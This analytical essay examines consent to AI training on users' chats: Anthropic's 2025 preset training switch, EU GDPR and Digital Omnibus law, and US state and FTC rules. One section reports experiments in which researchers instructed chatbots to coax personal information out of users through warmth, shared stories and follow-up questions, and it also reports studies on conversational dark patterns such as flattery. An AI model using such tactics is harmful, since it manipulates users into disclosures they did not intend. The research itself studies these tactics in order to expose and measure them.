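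*Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a briefing on the website of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), describes the window where Claude users could accept new terms. It had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labeled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Users who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to both the new terms and the use of their chats for training. To refuse training, they had to turn the switch off before accepting. They could also press "Not now" and decide later.

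Reports at the time gave a deadline of 28 September, but Anthropic's notice now gives 8 October, so the company seems to have extended it. After the deadline, people had to either allow or refuse training on their chats to keep using Claude. If they allowed it, Anthropic would also store those chats for five years instead of 30 days. The change applied only to new chats and old ones that a user resumed.

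Anthropic said the data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It also said it filtered or obscured sensitive data and did not sell users' data. Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, written for the technology news site TechCrunch, doubted that these benefits fully explained why the company wanted the data. The stated reasons may well be true but incomplete, since better models also help the company compete.

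Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The label "opt-out" fits the switch, which was on until the user turned it off, but it fits the whole procedure less well because existing users had to press something before Anthropic treated them as having agreed. In that respect, Anthropic asked more of them than a company does when it changes its policy and waits for complaints.

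Anthropic informed users fairly well. It interrupted them inside the product to present the choice, and its public notice stated how the data would be used, how long it would be stored and the deadline. However, the notice covered the benefits more fully than the risks. It said that by taking part people would "help us improve model safety", but did not mention that a model can memorize text.

It is unknown whether people understood the request, but many participants in Malki and colleagues' British survey misunderstood what a similar switch would do. The rule about resumed chats is also easy to miss. Suppose the woman with the numb fingers has kept one long conversation about her symptoms since March. If she allows training in September and then adds a question to that conversation, the old chat comes under the new terms. People who rely on an assistant to keep track of something over months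 are the most likely to resume an old chat in this way.

The request passes the voluntary test better than many others because she could refuse training and keep using Claude, with no stated loss of features. The deadline pressured her to answer, but not to say yes. The preset switch is a separate problem because it can lead people to agree when they would have been equally content to refuse.

The design was weakest on specificity. Training had its own switch, but a single button both accepted the new terms and confirmed the training choice, so a person who only wanted to get back to work could press it without noticing that they were doing both. Christakis pointed out that Anthropic also tied longer storage to training.

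Users could revoke consent only for future training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?*, a user does this by opening a menu, selecting Settings and then Privacy, and turning the switch off. This takes more effort than pressing "Accept" but is easy for someone who knows the setting exists. In October 2025, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* stated that the company would retain the data of users who allowed training for up to five years. Anthropic now specifies that it may retain the data "in a de-identified format" in its training systems. The new wording is more reassuring, but people who decided in 2025 could not have taken it into account.

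Anthropic could have measured how much the preset mattered by showing some randomly chosen users a switch that was off. Suppose 80% of people had agreed with the switch on and 30% with it off. About half of all users would have given whichever answer the company had selected, and their agreement would be weak evidence of what they wanted. If the figures had been 80% and 75%, the objection to the preset would be much weaker. The experiments with cookie banners suggest that the gap would be considerable, but we cannot infer from them how large it would be among people who use a product every day.

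### How a conversation draws people out

An assistant can ask for information many times in a conversation, and each answer is a disclosure. Shi and colleagues define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies that steer people toward beliefs, decisions or behavior they might not otherwise adopt. Their definition, unlike Luguri and Strahilevitz's, includes patterns that no designer knowingly created. For example, a model trained on people's ratings may flatter users because people rate flattering answers highly.

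Several ordinary features of conversation can increase disclosure. If the assistant replies warmly to the woman's message about her fingers, she may feel that it is on her side. Reciprocity can also play a part because people tend to answer one confidence with another, even though a chatbot has no private life and can only offer stories about other people. Follow-up questions divide a large disclosure into small ones, and answering each may feel easier than explaining why she would rather not. An assistant can also appeal to the relationship, for example by suggesting that she can tell it anything. Refusing may then feel like rebuffing a friend, although in practice she would be withholding information from a company that would handle it under its customer-data policy.

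In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested some of these methods on 502 people recruited through Prolific. They built 12 chatbots by pairing each of three open models with four sets of instructions, and randomly assigned each participant to one chatbot. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience of talking to a chatbot. Afterward, they rated the conversation, learned the study's real purpose and could withdraw their data. Software counted the personal details participants revealed across 103 categories, and its counts agreed well with a researcher's in a sample of 60 conversations.

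| Chatbot's approach | Personal information disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Share of the 40 people confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Least, mostly close to none | Lower | 7.5% |
| Asked openly for personal information | Most | Higher | 40% |
| Helped first, then asked | Most | Higher | 42.5% |
| Helped and asked, with empathy and shared stories | In between | Lower | 10% |

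The empathetic chatbots got less information than the two blunter kinds. But people considered them less risky, trusted them about as much as the ordinary chatbots and seldom gave them false details. No participant reported discomfort with them, whereas people expressed discomfort in a third of conversations with the chatbots that asked openly, and one said, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Someone who wants accurate data and no complaints might therefore prefer the empathetic chatbots, even though they collect less.

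This result builds on Niu and Mazhar's survey, which linked perceived empathy to lower privacy concern but could not show that one caused the other. Zhan and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, and the empathetic ones took the same approach as those that helped first and then asked, but added emotional support, so that support probably lowered people's sense of risk. However, it combined sympathy, acceptance, stories and assurances of confidentiality, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The distinction is important because a false assurance of confidentiality would be deception, which sympathy need not be.

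In 85% of their conversations, the ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal information, so the comparison with them mainly shows that people reveal more when asked. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income.

Zhan and colleagues also invited 50 other people to fill in an optional form in return for a more personalized chat. Only 24% entered anything, and the three who completed every field gave false information. Of the people who talked to the two most successful chatbots, at least 93% disclosed something. Conversation seems far better than a form at getting people to disclose information, though people saw the form before any conversation had given them a reason to share.

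The researchers instructed some of their chatbots to extract personal information, and the chatbots without such instructions rarely asked for it, so these experiments do not show that ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude tries to extract it. Mainstream assistants have their own instructions, more capable models and, often, months of history with a user, none of which the study tested. Each participant completed only one session of about 20 minutes, including the questionnaire. The study's warning applies most directly to chatbots that outside developers build and offer through larger services, where a user might trust a developer she knows nothing about because she trusts the service.

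### Whether people notice

People who recognize that a chatbot is steering them can at least decide whether to go along with it. Shi and colleagues identified 11 conversational dark patterns from earlier research and 482 reported incidents. For each pattern, they wrote a scenario with a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same message. They then interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29, asking whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

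Participants recognized some of the 11 patterns much more often than others. Of the 34 participants, 31 objected to a sexual role-play with a child and 31 to unrequested product recommendations, but only 19 noticed needlessly long replies and 17 noticed excessive flattery. These rates are a better guide than the paper's overall figure of 83%, which conflicts with its statement that participants recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, or 68%. People were good at spotting replies that broke a rule or promoted a product, but they expected an assistant to be friendly, so warmth is harder to recognize than an intrusive question as a way of eliciting information.

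One participant said that an unprompted personal question had crossed a line and made them uncomfortable, but did not call it manipulation. The same participant thought such a question could be fun in a conversation meant as entertainment. People who recognized a manipulative reply were not deceived by it, yet by the researchers' count they still preferred it about 18% of the time, often because it was comforting or convenient.

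The study probably overestimates how often people notice such patterns in ordinary use. Participants could compare two replies side by side, an interviewer had asked them to look for manipulation, and they were reading about someone else's problem. A person who is frightened about her own hand, or attached to the assistant, has less reason to study how it phrases its questions.

### Telling manipulation from helpful questions

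An assistant that never asked anything personal would often give poor advice. If the woman mentions only that her fingers are numb, a careful assistant may need to ask which fingers, how long they have been numb, and what medicine she takes. A doctor would kindly ask the same questions. So a question isn't manipulative just because it is personal or warmly worded.

Relevance is a better guide, and one can give it a rough value. Suppose that one in five people with her symptoms takes a medicine that could explain them. General advice is worth 5 to each person, and advice that takes account of the medicine is worth 10 to those who take it. Without asking, the assistant provides a value of 5. If it asks, it provides on average

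0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.

The question is worth 1, so it helps people if they lose less than 1 in privacy by answering it. Asking for her surname would not change the advice, so any loss of privacy would be too great. One of Zhan and colleagues' participants applied much the same test. The participant wanted advice on changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and age.

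A relevant question can still lead to more disclosure than the user expected. When a woman names her medicine to get advice, her reply may also become training data if that setting is on. The assistant's question has increased the amount of information covered by a permission she may never have thought about, even though the question was a good one and did not manipulate her. This matters more as the assistant's questions become more helpful.

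Researchers could test whether an assistant needs a personal fact by giving it the same medical request with and without that fact, then having doctors judge the answers without knowing which was which. If an assistant regularly asks for facts that do not improve its answers, helpfulness cannot explain the questions. Researchers could also see what happens when a user declines to answer. A helpful assistant would explain what it cannot tell her without the fact, then answer as well as it can. If it pressed her, acted hurt or withheld unrelated help, it would be using the relationship to pressure her. Researchers could check any promise of secrecy against the company's rules on storage and human review.

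A company's own records would be even more revealing, though outsiders rarely see them. Companies compare versions of an assistant before choosing one, and the records could show whether they chose a warmer version because people got better answers or because they talked longer and disclosed more. Intent matters more for deciding how much to blame the company than for deciding whether the user consented, because a model that learned to coax people by accident can weaken their control over a disclosure as much as one designed to do so.

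The most useful experiment would combine these measures with what people want. Bogliacino describes an online study of 7,430 people in six countries that tested whether dark patterns led them to make choices inconsistent with preferences the researchers had elicited. In a similar study of a mainstream assistant, researchers could first ask people which facts they would be willing to share for a given purpose, then randomly assign them to a warm or a neutral version that asked the same questions. A week later, the researchers could ask them whether they wanted the company to keep what they had said. If the warm version led people to reveal more than they had wanted to, gave them no better answers and left them with more regret, that would be good evidence of manipulation. If it gave them better answers and they were still content a week later, the warmth had probably just made it easier to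 give the assistant the information it needed.

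## Consent and its alternatives in European data protection law

In the European Union, a company cannot get valid consent from a switch that is on by default. It may still be allowed to train on a user's conversations, because consent is only one of six legal bases in the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. The company can also rely on its contract with her, for example, or on a legitimate interest, which doesn't require her agreement but must be weighed against her interests and rights. If the woman with the numb fingers lived in Europe and had relied on the same assistant for a year, her say over a new use of her chats would depend largely on which legal basis the company chose.

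### What the GDPR counts as consent

Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Article 7 lets the person withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it. In a dispute, the company has to prove that she consented.

These conditions resemble the five tests for meaningful consent, except that the company does not have to show that she understood. It only has to make its request in clear and plain language, separate from other terms. The GDPR is stricter about silence. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies, because a user who leaves it ticked may not have noticed it. A training switch that is on by default would fail for the same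 reason if the company relied on consent.

"Freely given" is the hardest condition to apply. According to the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". They also advise against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority is asking for it. Regulators have applied the same reasoning to employers. A company that provides an AI assistant has no such authority over its users, but someone who depends on the assistant to keep her job may find it almost as hard to refuse consent.

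Under Article 7(4), courts and regulators deciding whether consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of whether a company made its service conditional on consent to a use of data that the service did not need. The company has to process the woman's question to answer it, but it can answer without training on it. If it told her to accept training or leave, it would find it very hard to prove that she consented freely.

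### Dominance as a factor in free consent

In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining people's accounts with data from other services and websites unless they consented. Facebook's owner, now Meta, challenged the order, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether people could freely consent to a request from a dominant company. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court ruled that dominance does not by itself rule out valid consent, but is an important factor because it can create a clear imbalance and limit people's freedom to refuse.

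The Court also held that, for consent to be free, users must be able to refuse each use of their data that is not necessary for the contract without giving up the service altogether. The company must therefore offer them an equivalent service without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

A company's dominance in a market is different from a person's dependence on it. A small company can have users who could hardly manage without it, and many users of a dominant one might barely notice if it disappeared. But the Court's requirement helps dependent users of either company, since they could refuse a data use without losing the service.

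### Consent or pay

Meta took up the Court's remark about a fee and, from November 2023, offered Europeans a choice between consenting to personalized advertising and paying at least €9.99 a month for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, responded in April 2024 with Opinion 08/2024 on "consent or pay". It concluded that large platforms would in most cases not obtain valid consent by offering only those two options, and urged them to consider a third option, a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data.

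Suppose a user would pay up to €6 a month to keep her data out of personalized advertising. If her only alternative to consenting is a fee of €9.99 a month, she consents. If she had a third option, a free version with ads that are less personalized, she would refuse. Her consent in the first case shows only that she valued refusing at less than €9.99 a month.

The Board lists how much a person relies on the service among the factors that can create an imbalance of power. It also considers that losing access to a platform can be a detriment if the platform is important to people's social or working lives, particularly if they are locked in. This is the closest European guidance comes to treating dependence itself as a reason to doubt consent. But the opinion addresses large platforms and behavioral advertising, so applying it to training by an assistant company requires an analogy.

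The opinion is also not binding, which is why the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to it in April 2025. That same month, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law that requires certain very large companies to offer a less personalized but equivalent service to people who refuse to have their data combined. The fine covered the version of consent or pay that Meta ran between March and November 2024. In December 2025, Meta committed to giving EU users a choice of less personalized advertising from January 2026. In an August 2025 case about the newspaper *Der Standard*, an Austrian court held that readers had to be able to consent to some purposes and refuse others.

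OpenAI's approach to advertising in ChatGPT partly resembles the Board's third option, because free users who decline personalization see advertisements based on the current chat. On a news site, an advertisement that matches the page reveals little about the reader. An assistant matches advertisements to what the user has just typed, so they can depend on personal data even when the company ignores her history.

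### Why companies rely on legitimate interest for training

A company that asked for consent to training would have to wait for each user to say yes, and many never would. If a user later withdrew consent, the company would have to stop using their data and, if it had no other legal basis, erase it. The data would still influence models already trained on it. The woman also could not consent for other people she mentions, such as her sister. If the company relies on legitimate interest instead, it can start with everyone's chats and remove those of people who object.

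Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, finding no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train it. In April, it told OpenAI to rely on either consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with users. OpenAI restored the service later that month, after giving Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024, the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

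The Garante also acted against Luka, the US company behind the AI companion Replika. It blocked the service in February 2023 because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, finding that the company had not identified a legal basis for its data uses by the time of the block and had no working age checks. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Replika's users were more likely than most to be emotionally dependent, but the Garante fined Luka for failures that would have been unlawful with any users, so the decision does not settle whether an attached user can consent freely.

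### The three steps applied to chat data

A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass a three-step test. It must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB explained in Opinion 28/2024 how the test applies to AI models.

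The first step is fairly easy. The interest must be lawful, real and precisely stated, and the Board gave developing a conversational assistant as an example that could qualify. "To make our assistant better at explaining medical terms in French" would be precise enough for a person to judge.

Necessity is a more serious obstacle for chat data than for text collected from the web. The company must show that no less intrusive method would work as well. It cannot practically contact everyone whose words appear on the web, but it can ask its own users. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice suggested that the association could have asked its members first. The same reasoning might apply to a company that wants to use its assistant's chats. If it had 50 million European users and one in ten agreed to share their chats,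 it would have chats from five million people and would need to explain why those were not enough.

It might have a good answer. Volunteers could use fewer languages than other users or ask about fewer subjects, so a model trained only on their chats could serve everyone else worse. But a company could test this by training small models on volunteers' chats and on a wider sample, then comparing the results. Anthropic's earlier success with opt-in training does not settle the question, because its assistant might have been better still with more chats.

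In the third step, the Board asks regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company and the setting in which they shared the data. A user who confides in an assistant may not expect the company to train on what she said, even if a policy mentions it. The company can tip the balance in its favor with safeguards, such as removing identifying details, giving people time to object before it uses new chats, honoring objections without asking for reasons, and preventing the model from repeating personal data.

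In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, however, the Court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could outweigh the rights of Facebook's users, given how much data Meta collected and how little users could expect it to be used that way. An assistant company that trains only on chats in its own service collects data less widely than Meta did, but those chats can be more intimate than a record of the websites someone has visited.

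### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to AI training. A German consumer organization had asked it to block Meta's plan to start training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts a few days later. The court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, saw no equally effective alternative that was less intrusive, and found that Meta's interest outweighed those of users. It counted in Meta's favor that the posts were already public, that Meta removed some identifying details, and that people could object or make their posts private.

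The ruling came in urgent proceedings, in which a court examines the case more briefly than in a full trial. It also supports training on private chats less strongly than training on public posts, because the woman has not published what she told the assistant and cannot keep using it for her symptoms without typing them. Her situation is most like that of the Facebook users in that she can object, and an assistant company could not rely on the court's reasoning without that safeguard.

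### When health data need explicit consent

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special-category data, such as health information, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care by professionals bound to secrecy, and data that a person has "manifestly made public". For a private health chat with a general-purpose assistant, explicit consent is usually the most plausible exception.

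Health data are a broad category. In 2024, the Court of Justice held that a customer's order for pharmacy medicines could reveal health data even if none of the medicines required a prescription. The woman's account of her numb fingers clearly counts as health data, and her later request for a keyboard that is easy on a numb hand probably does too.

Explicit consent requires an express statement, such as ticking an empty box beside "I agree to the use of my health information in training". Typing a health question is not clearly such a statement, even if the company uses the information only to answer it. On a strict reading, companies would therefore need to ask for explicit consent before answering health questions, which could annoy people who plainly want an answer. A sensible company could ask once for permission to answer and separately for permission to train, and still answer users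 who refuse training.

A company could instead filter out the sensitive chats, but the filter would have to work well. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains one sensitive item. The Cologne court applied the prohibition less strictly. It treated sensitive information in users' own public posts as manifestly made public, and held that the prohibition would protect other people mentioned in posts only once they asked Meta to remove their data. Neither argument fits the woman's private messages well, because she made nothing public and her sister has no way of knowing that the assistant has her diagnosis.

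### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed to settle part of this argument on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) quotes its new Article 88c, under which a company could pursue "the development and operation of an AI system" as a legitimate interest, except where other laws require consent. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) points out that this would end the debate over whether legitimate interest could support training AI, and extend that legal basis to operating it. Operation could plausibly include memory and some kinds of personalization.

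Supporters value the provision for its legal certainty. The think tank CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) counts it as a gain because it would remove legal doubts holding back European developers. But according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement of February 2026, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, considered a special provision unnecessary because companies could already rely on legitimate interest in some cases. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the two regulators recommended explicitly mentioning the three-step test if lawmakers kept the provision.

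The regulators have a point about certainty. Companies are usually most unsure whether their own projects would pass the balancing test, and a law that confirms the legal basis but keeps the test would not resolve that. The provision would help more against the argument that training can never be a legitimate interest, but few regulators still made that argument by 2025.

The member states took almost a year to agree in the Council of the EU. Several disliked having a rule for one technology in a law that otherwise treats all technologies alike. Latvia warned in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026) that an exemption for AI alone could undermine this neutrality. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that Bulgaria and Estonia agreed with Latvia, and that Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real data. Germany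 and others pressed for looser rules. An agreement planned for June failed after a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a common position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German government's complaints included weak protection for trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote was not a defense of users' consent.

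According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the AI rule, now numbered Article 88bis, would let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest without asking for consent, but they would still have to weigh people's interests against their own. Training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the sensitive data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

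The right to object matters a great deal to people who use assistants. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) describes the Commission's version as making this right unconditional, while Cornelißen describes the Council's as applying the ordinary right in Article 21 of the GDPR. Except in direct marketing, a person who uses the ordinary right must point to her particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. To explain her situation, the woman might have to tell the company more about her health.

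It is also unclear whether the exemption for leftover sensitive data would cover what people type. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, stated that the exemption should not cover sensitive data "collected through prompts" while an AI system was in use. Under that wording, a company could not treat the woman's symptoms as accidental residue in its training data. This is sensible, because a company that invites health questions should expect to receive health data. However, the October position has replaced that draft, so the exclusion may not appear in the final law.

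By early December 2026, none of this was law. Parliament was due to adopt its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. A draft report by two of its committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members proposed more than 1,500 amendments, and Ströbele Romero found that the two lead negotiators strongly disagreed. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejected any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wanted real deregulation. The final text could therefore be considerably stricter or looser than the Council's.

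### Does legitimate interest protect users better?

There is a good argument that legitimate interest protects dependent users better than consent does. A consent screen lets a company rely on a click from someone who did not read the terms, did not understand how training uses data, or depended on the assistant too much to leave. Under legitimate interest, the company has to explain why it needs the data and what harm might follow, and a regulator can reject its reasoning even if no user has complained. The company must also consider people who never had a chance to agree, such as a relative the user mentions. Dependent users can take some reassurance from the fact that these duties still apply in full when they have little power to bargain.

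The argument depends on someone checking the company's work. In practice, the company makes the first assessment itself, users rarely see it, and a regulator may look at it only years later, after the company has trained several models. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts legitimate interest where companies apply the three steps correctly, but fears that a special rule for AI would create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is lawful, push consent aside and make the right to object ineffective.

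The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) goes further, calling the Council's position "digital expropriation" and arguing that it would automatically put companies' interests ahead of people's rights, even for data that people entered decades ago. That reading seems too strong, since by Cornelißen's account the provision still requires balancing the two. noyb's own earlier *Digital Omnibus* noted that companies would still need to carry out the three-step test under the Commission's version. But noyb is right that the outcome would depend heavily on enforcement, because a company could treat the new article as settling the balance in advance.

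People also have to know about a right to object before they can use it. Most of the British users Malki and colleagues surveyed did not know that they could opt out of training. The balancing test protects such people only if companies and regulators apply it honestly. Under a consent rule, companies could not train on the data of people who knew nothing about training, because those people would not have agreed to it.

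The disagreement is more about what happens to people who do nothing, and what others lose by refusing, than about the name of the legal basis. An opt-out that takes one click and leaves the service unchanged may be better for a dependent user than a consent screen warning that she will lose her history if she refuses. An opt-in request that leaves everything unchanged if she refuses would be better than either.

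### Four routes for one dependent user

Suppose the company wants to use a year of the woman's chats. The table compares four routes it might try, leaving aside for now that many of the chats concern her health. The "consent or pay" row covers personalized advertising, because that model has arisen mainly there, and the other rows cover training.

| Route | If she does nothing | What she must do to refuse | How her dependence matters |
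|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, with no loss if she refuses | The company may not train on her chats | Nothing | Very little, unless attachment or habit leads her to agree |
| Consent or pay | She cannot continue until she chooses | Pay the fee or leave | A great deal, because she cannot easily leave and may not be able to afford the fee |
| Legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object | The company may train if it passes the three steps | Find the setting and use it | Little if she loses nothing by objecting; more if she loses her history |
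| Legitimate interest, with only the Article 21 right | The company may train if it passes the three steps | Object and explain her situation | More, because a refusal by the company leaves her to choose between training and leaving |

The first route best protects her from pressure, though it leaves the company with the fewest chats to train on. The third route could also work well if the company told her about the setting inside the assistant, waited a few weeks before training, and left her saved history alone when she objected.

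Under current law, the company would normally need her explicit consent to train on her health messages, whatever legal basis it used for the rest of her chats. It could ask for that consent or exclude the messages. Excluding them would be difficult because, over a year, she dictated work reports, asked about her medicine and worried about her job in the same conversations. A filter that removed only the names of diseases would miss a sentence such as "I dropped the cup again this morning".

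## Opt-out rules in the United States and separate consent in China

Unlike a European company, an American company does not need a legal basis to train on its users' conversations. It may generally use chat data in any way it has disclosed unless a statute forbids it, and users who object have to find an opt-out setting or stop using the service. Chinese privacy law relies more on consent, and since July 2026 it has required some companion-like services to get separate consent before training on users' most sensitive messages. However, several American states require consent for health data, and the new Chinese rule probably does not cover most ordinary assistants.

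### What Californians can refuse

If the woman with the numb fingers lived in the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, would not help her. It binds doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not a company that runs a general-purpose assistant. California's Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018 and strengthened by voters in 2020, does apply to large assistant companies, but its best-known rights do little about training.

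| Right in California | What it lets her do | Does it reach the company's own training? |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out of sale or sharing | Stop the company from selling her data or passing them on for targeted advertising | No, if the company keeps the chats and trains its own model |
| Limit the use of sensitive information | Restrict the use of her health information to what she would expect from the service | Mostly not, because of two exceptions |
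| Delete | Have the company erase what it collected from her | It reaches saved chats, with exceptions; its effect on finished models is unclear |

The right to limit looks the most useful for a health conversation, but it has two exceptions that a company could plausibly say cover training. Companies may still use sensitive information to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" their own services, and the right does not cover information they collect without aiming to infer characteristics about a person. The right is stronger against an advertising system that infers from a user's chats that she has a nerve disorder.

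California's right to delete may be expanding to cover AI models. Since 2025, state law has recognized that an AI system that can output personal information can also contain it. A Californian could therefore argue that a company must remove her message from a trained model, though she would probably have to show that the model could reproduce it.

Even when users take no action, California lets companies use personal information only for the purpose they collected it for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context. State regulations base this limit on what people reasonably expect, and require consent for any use beyond that. It is debatable whether people expect companies to train on their chats. Most of Malki and colleagues' participants had thought of this possibility, but most of Zou's did not know whether their own assistant trained on chats. If a regulator decided that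 people do not expect it, companies would need users in California to opt in before training on their chats.

### When a click does not count as agreement

California defines consent much as the GDPR does, and its definition excludes acceptance of broad terms of use. It also excludes agreement obtained through dark patterns, which the law defines as interfaces that substantially subvert or impair people's choices. The company's intent is not decisive, so the rule could cover a design that nobody meant to be manipulative.

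California's regulations require choices to be symmetrical, so refusing must not take longer than accepting, and a "yes" button must not be more eye-catching than the "no" button. In March 2025, the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website let visitors accept advertising cookies in one step but required two steps to refuse them.

Anthropic's 2025 request had a prominent "Accept" button and a training switch that was already on, so it would be hard to defend under this standard. But the rule only cancels the user's agreement, which matters only if the company needed it. If California law lets a company train on chats without asking, the company can keep training even if the user's click doesn't count as consent.

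### Stricter health laws and the chatbot laws of 2026

*Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025) reports that 19 other states had consumer privacy laws by November 2025. Most of these laws require consent before a company processes sensitive data, but they define it differently. Virginia's definition covers data that reveal a health diagnosis, but the woman has described only symptoms.

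Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, would protect her better. It covers information about a person's physical or mental health and requires consent for any processing that is not necessary for the service she requested. A company can answer a question about numb fingers without training on it, so it would probably need her opt-in consent to train on her message, unless it first made the message impossible to link to her. Accepting general terms does not count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through deceptive design. Residents can sue over violations.

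Connecticut took a milder approach. Since July 2026, companies there have had to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. This makes the notices more informative, but it helps only people who read them.

New laws written for chatbots mostly concern safety. MLex (2026) reported in June that more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots to keep them from encouraging self-harm or sexual content. At least seven had enacted rules on how chatbots interact with minors. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, though committee members expected it to be hard to pass. These measures could protect vulnerable people from harmful replies but leave companies free to train on what those people said.

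Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills and warned that differing state rules would complicate compliance without protecting children. This concern is reasonable when states require conflicting safety features, but it is weaker for state rules on training, because a company could satisfy most of them by asking everyone for consent.

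### What the Federal Trade Commission can do about changed terms

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

In February 2024, the agency applied both ideas to AI in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). It warned companies against adopting looser data practices, such as using data for AI training, and telling consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms (quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024). Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) took this to mean that updating a privacy policy alone may no longer be sufficient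 notice.

The post cited the case of Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data it already held. In its 2004 settlement with the FTC, it agreed to get opt-in consent before applying such changes to data collected earlier. It also gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

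Even under the American approach, a company may therefore need opt-in consent to use data it already holds in a way it promised not to. Anthropic largely avoided this problem in 2025 by interrupting users with a notice and applying the change only to new and resumed chats. The FTC could much more easily act against a company that promised not to train on chats and then quietly began training on years of old ones.

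The FTC could also consider dependence when it applies the unfairness test. A new user can avoid unwelcome terms by choosing another assistant, but someone who would lose a year's record of her symptoms by switching might not reasonably be able to. No FTC case about assistants appears to have relied on this argument. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, so a company may risk little by testing the ban's limits.

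### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to order seven companies to answer questions about AI companions, mainly because of concerns about children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The agency used a power that lets it conduct broad studies without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

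The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines a companion as a generative AI product that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support or professional advice. The inquiry would therefore cover ChatGPT and Gemini as well as products sold as companions. The companies must describe the inferences they draw from conversations, who can see them, how long data remain after a user asks for deletion, and every material change since January 2022 in how they handle personal information.

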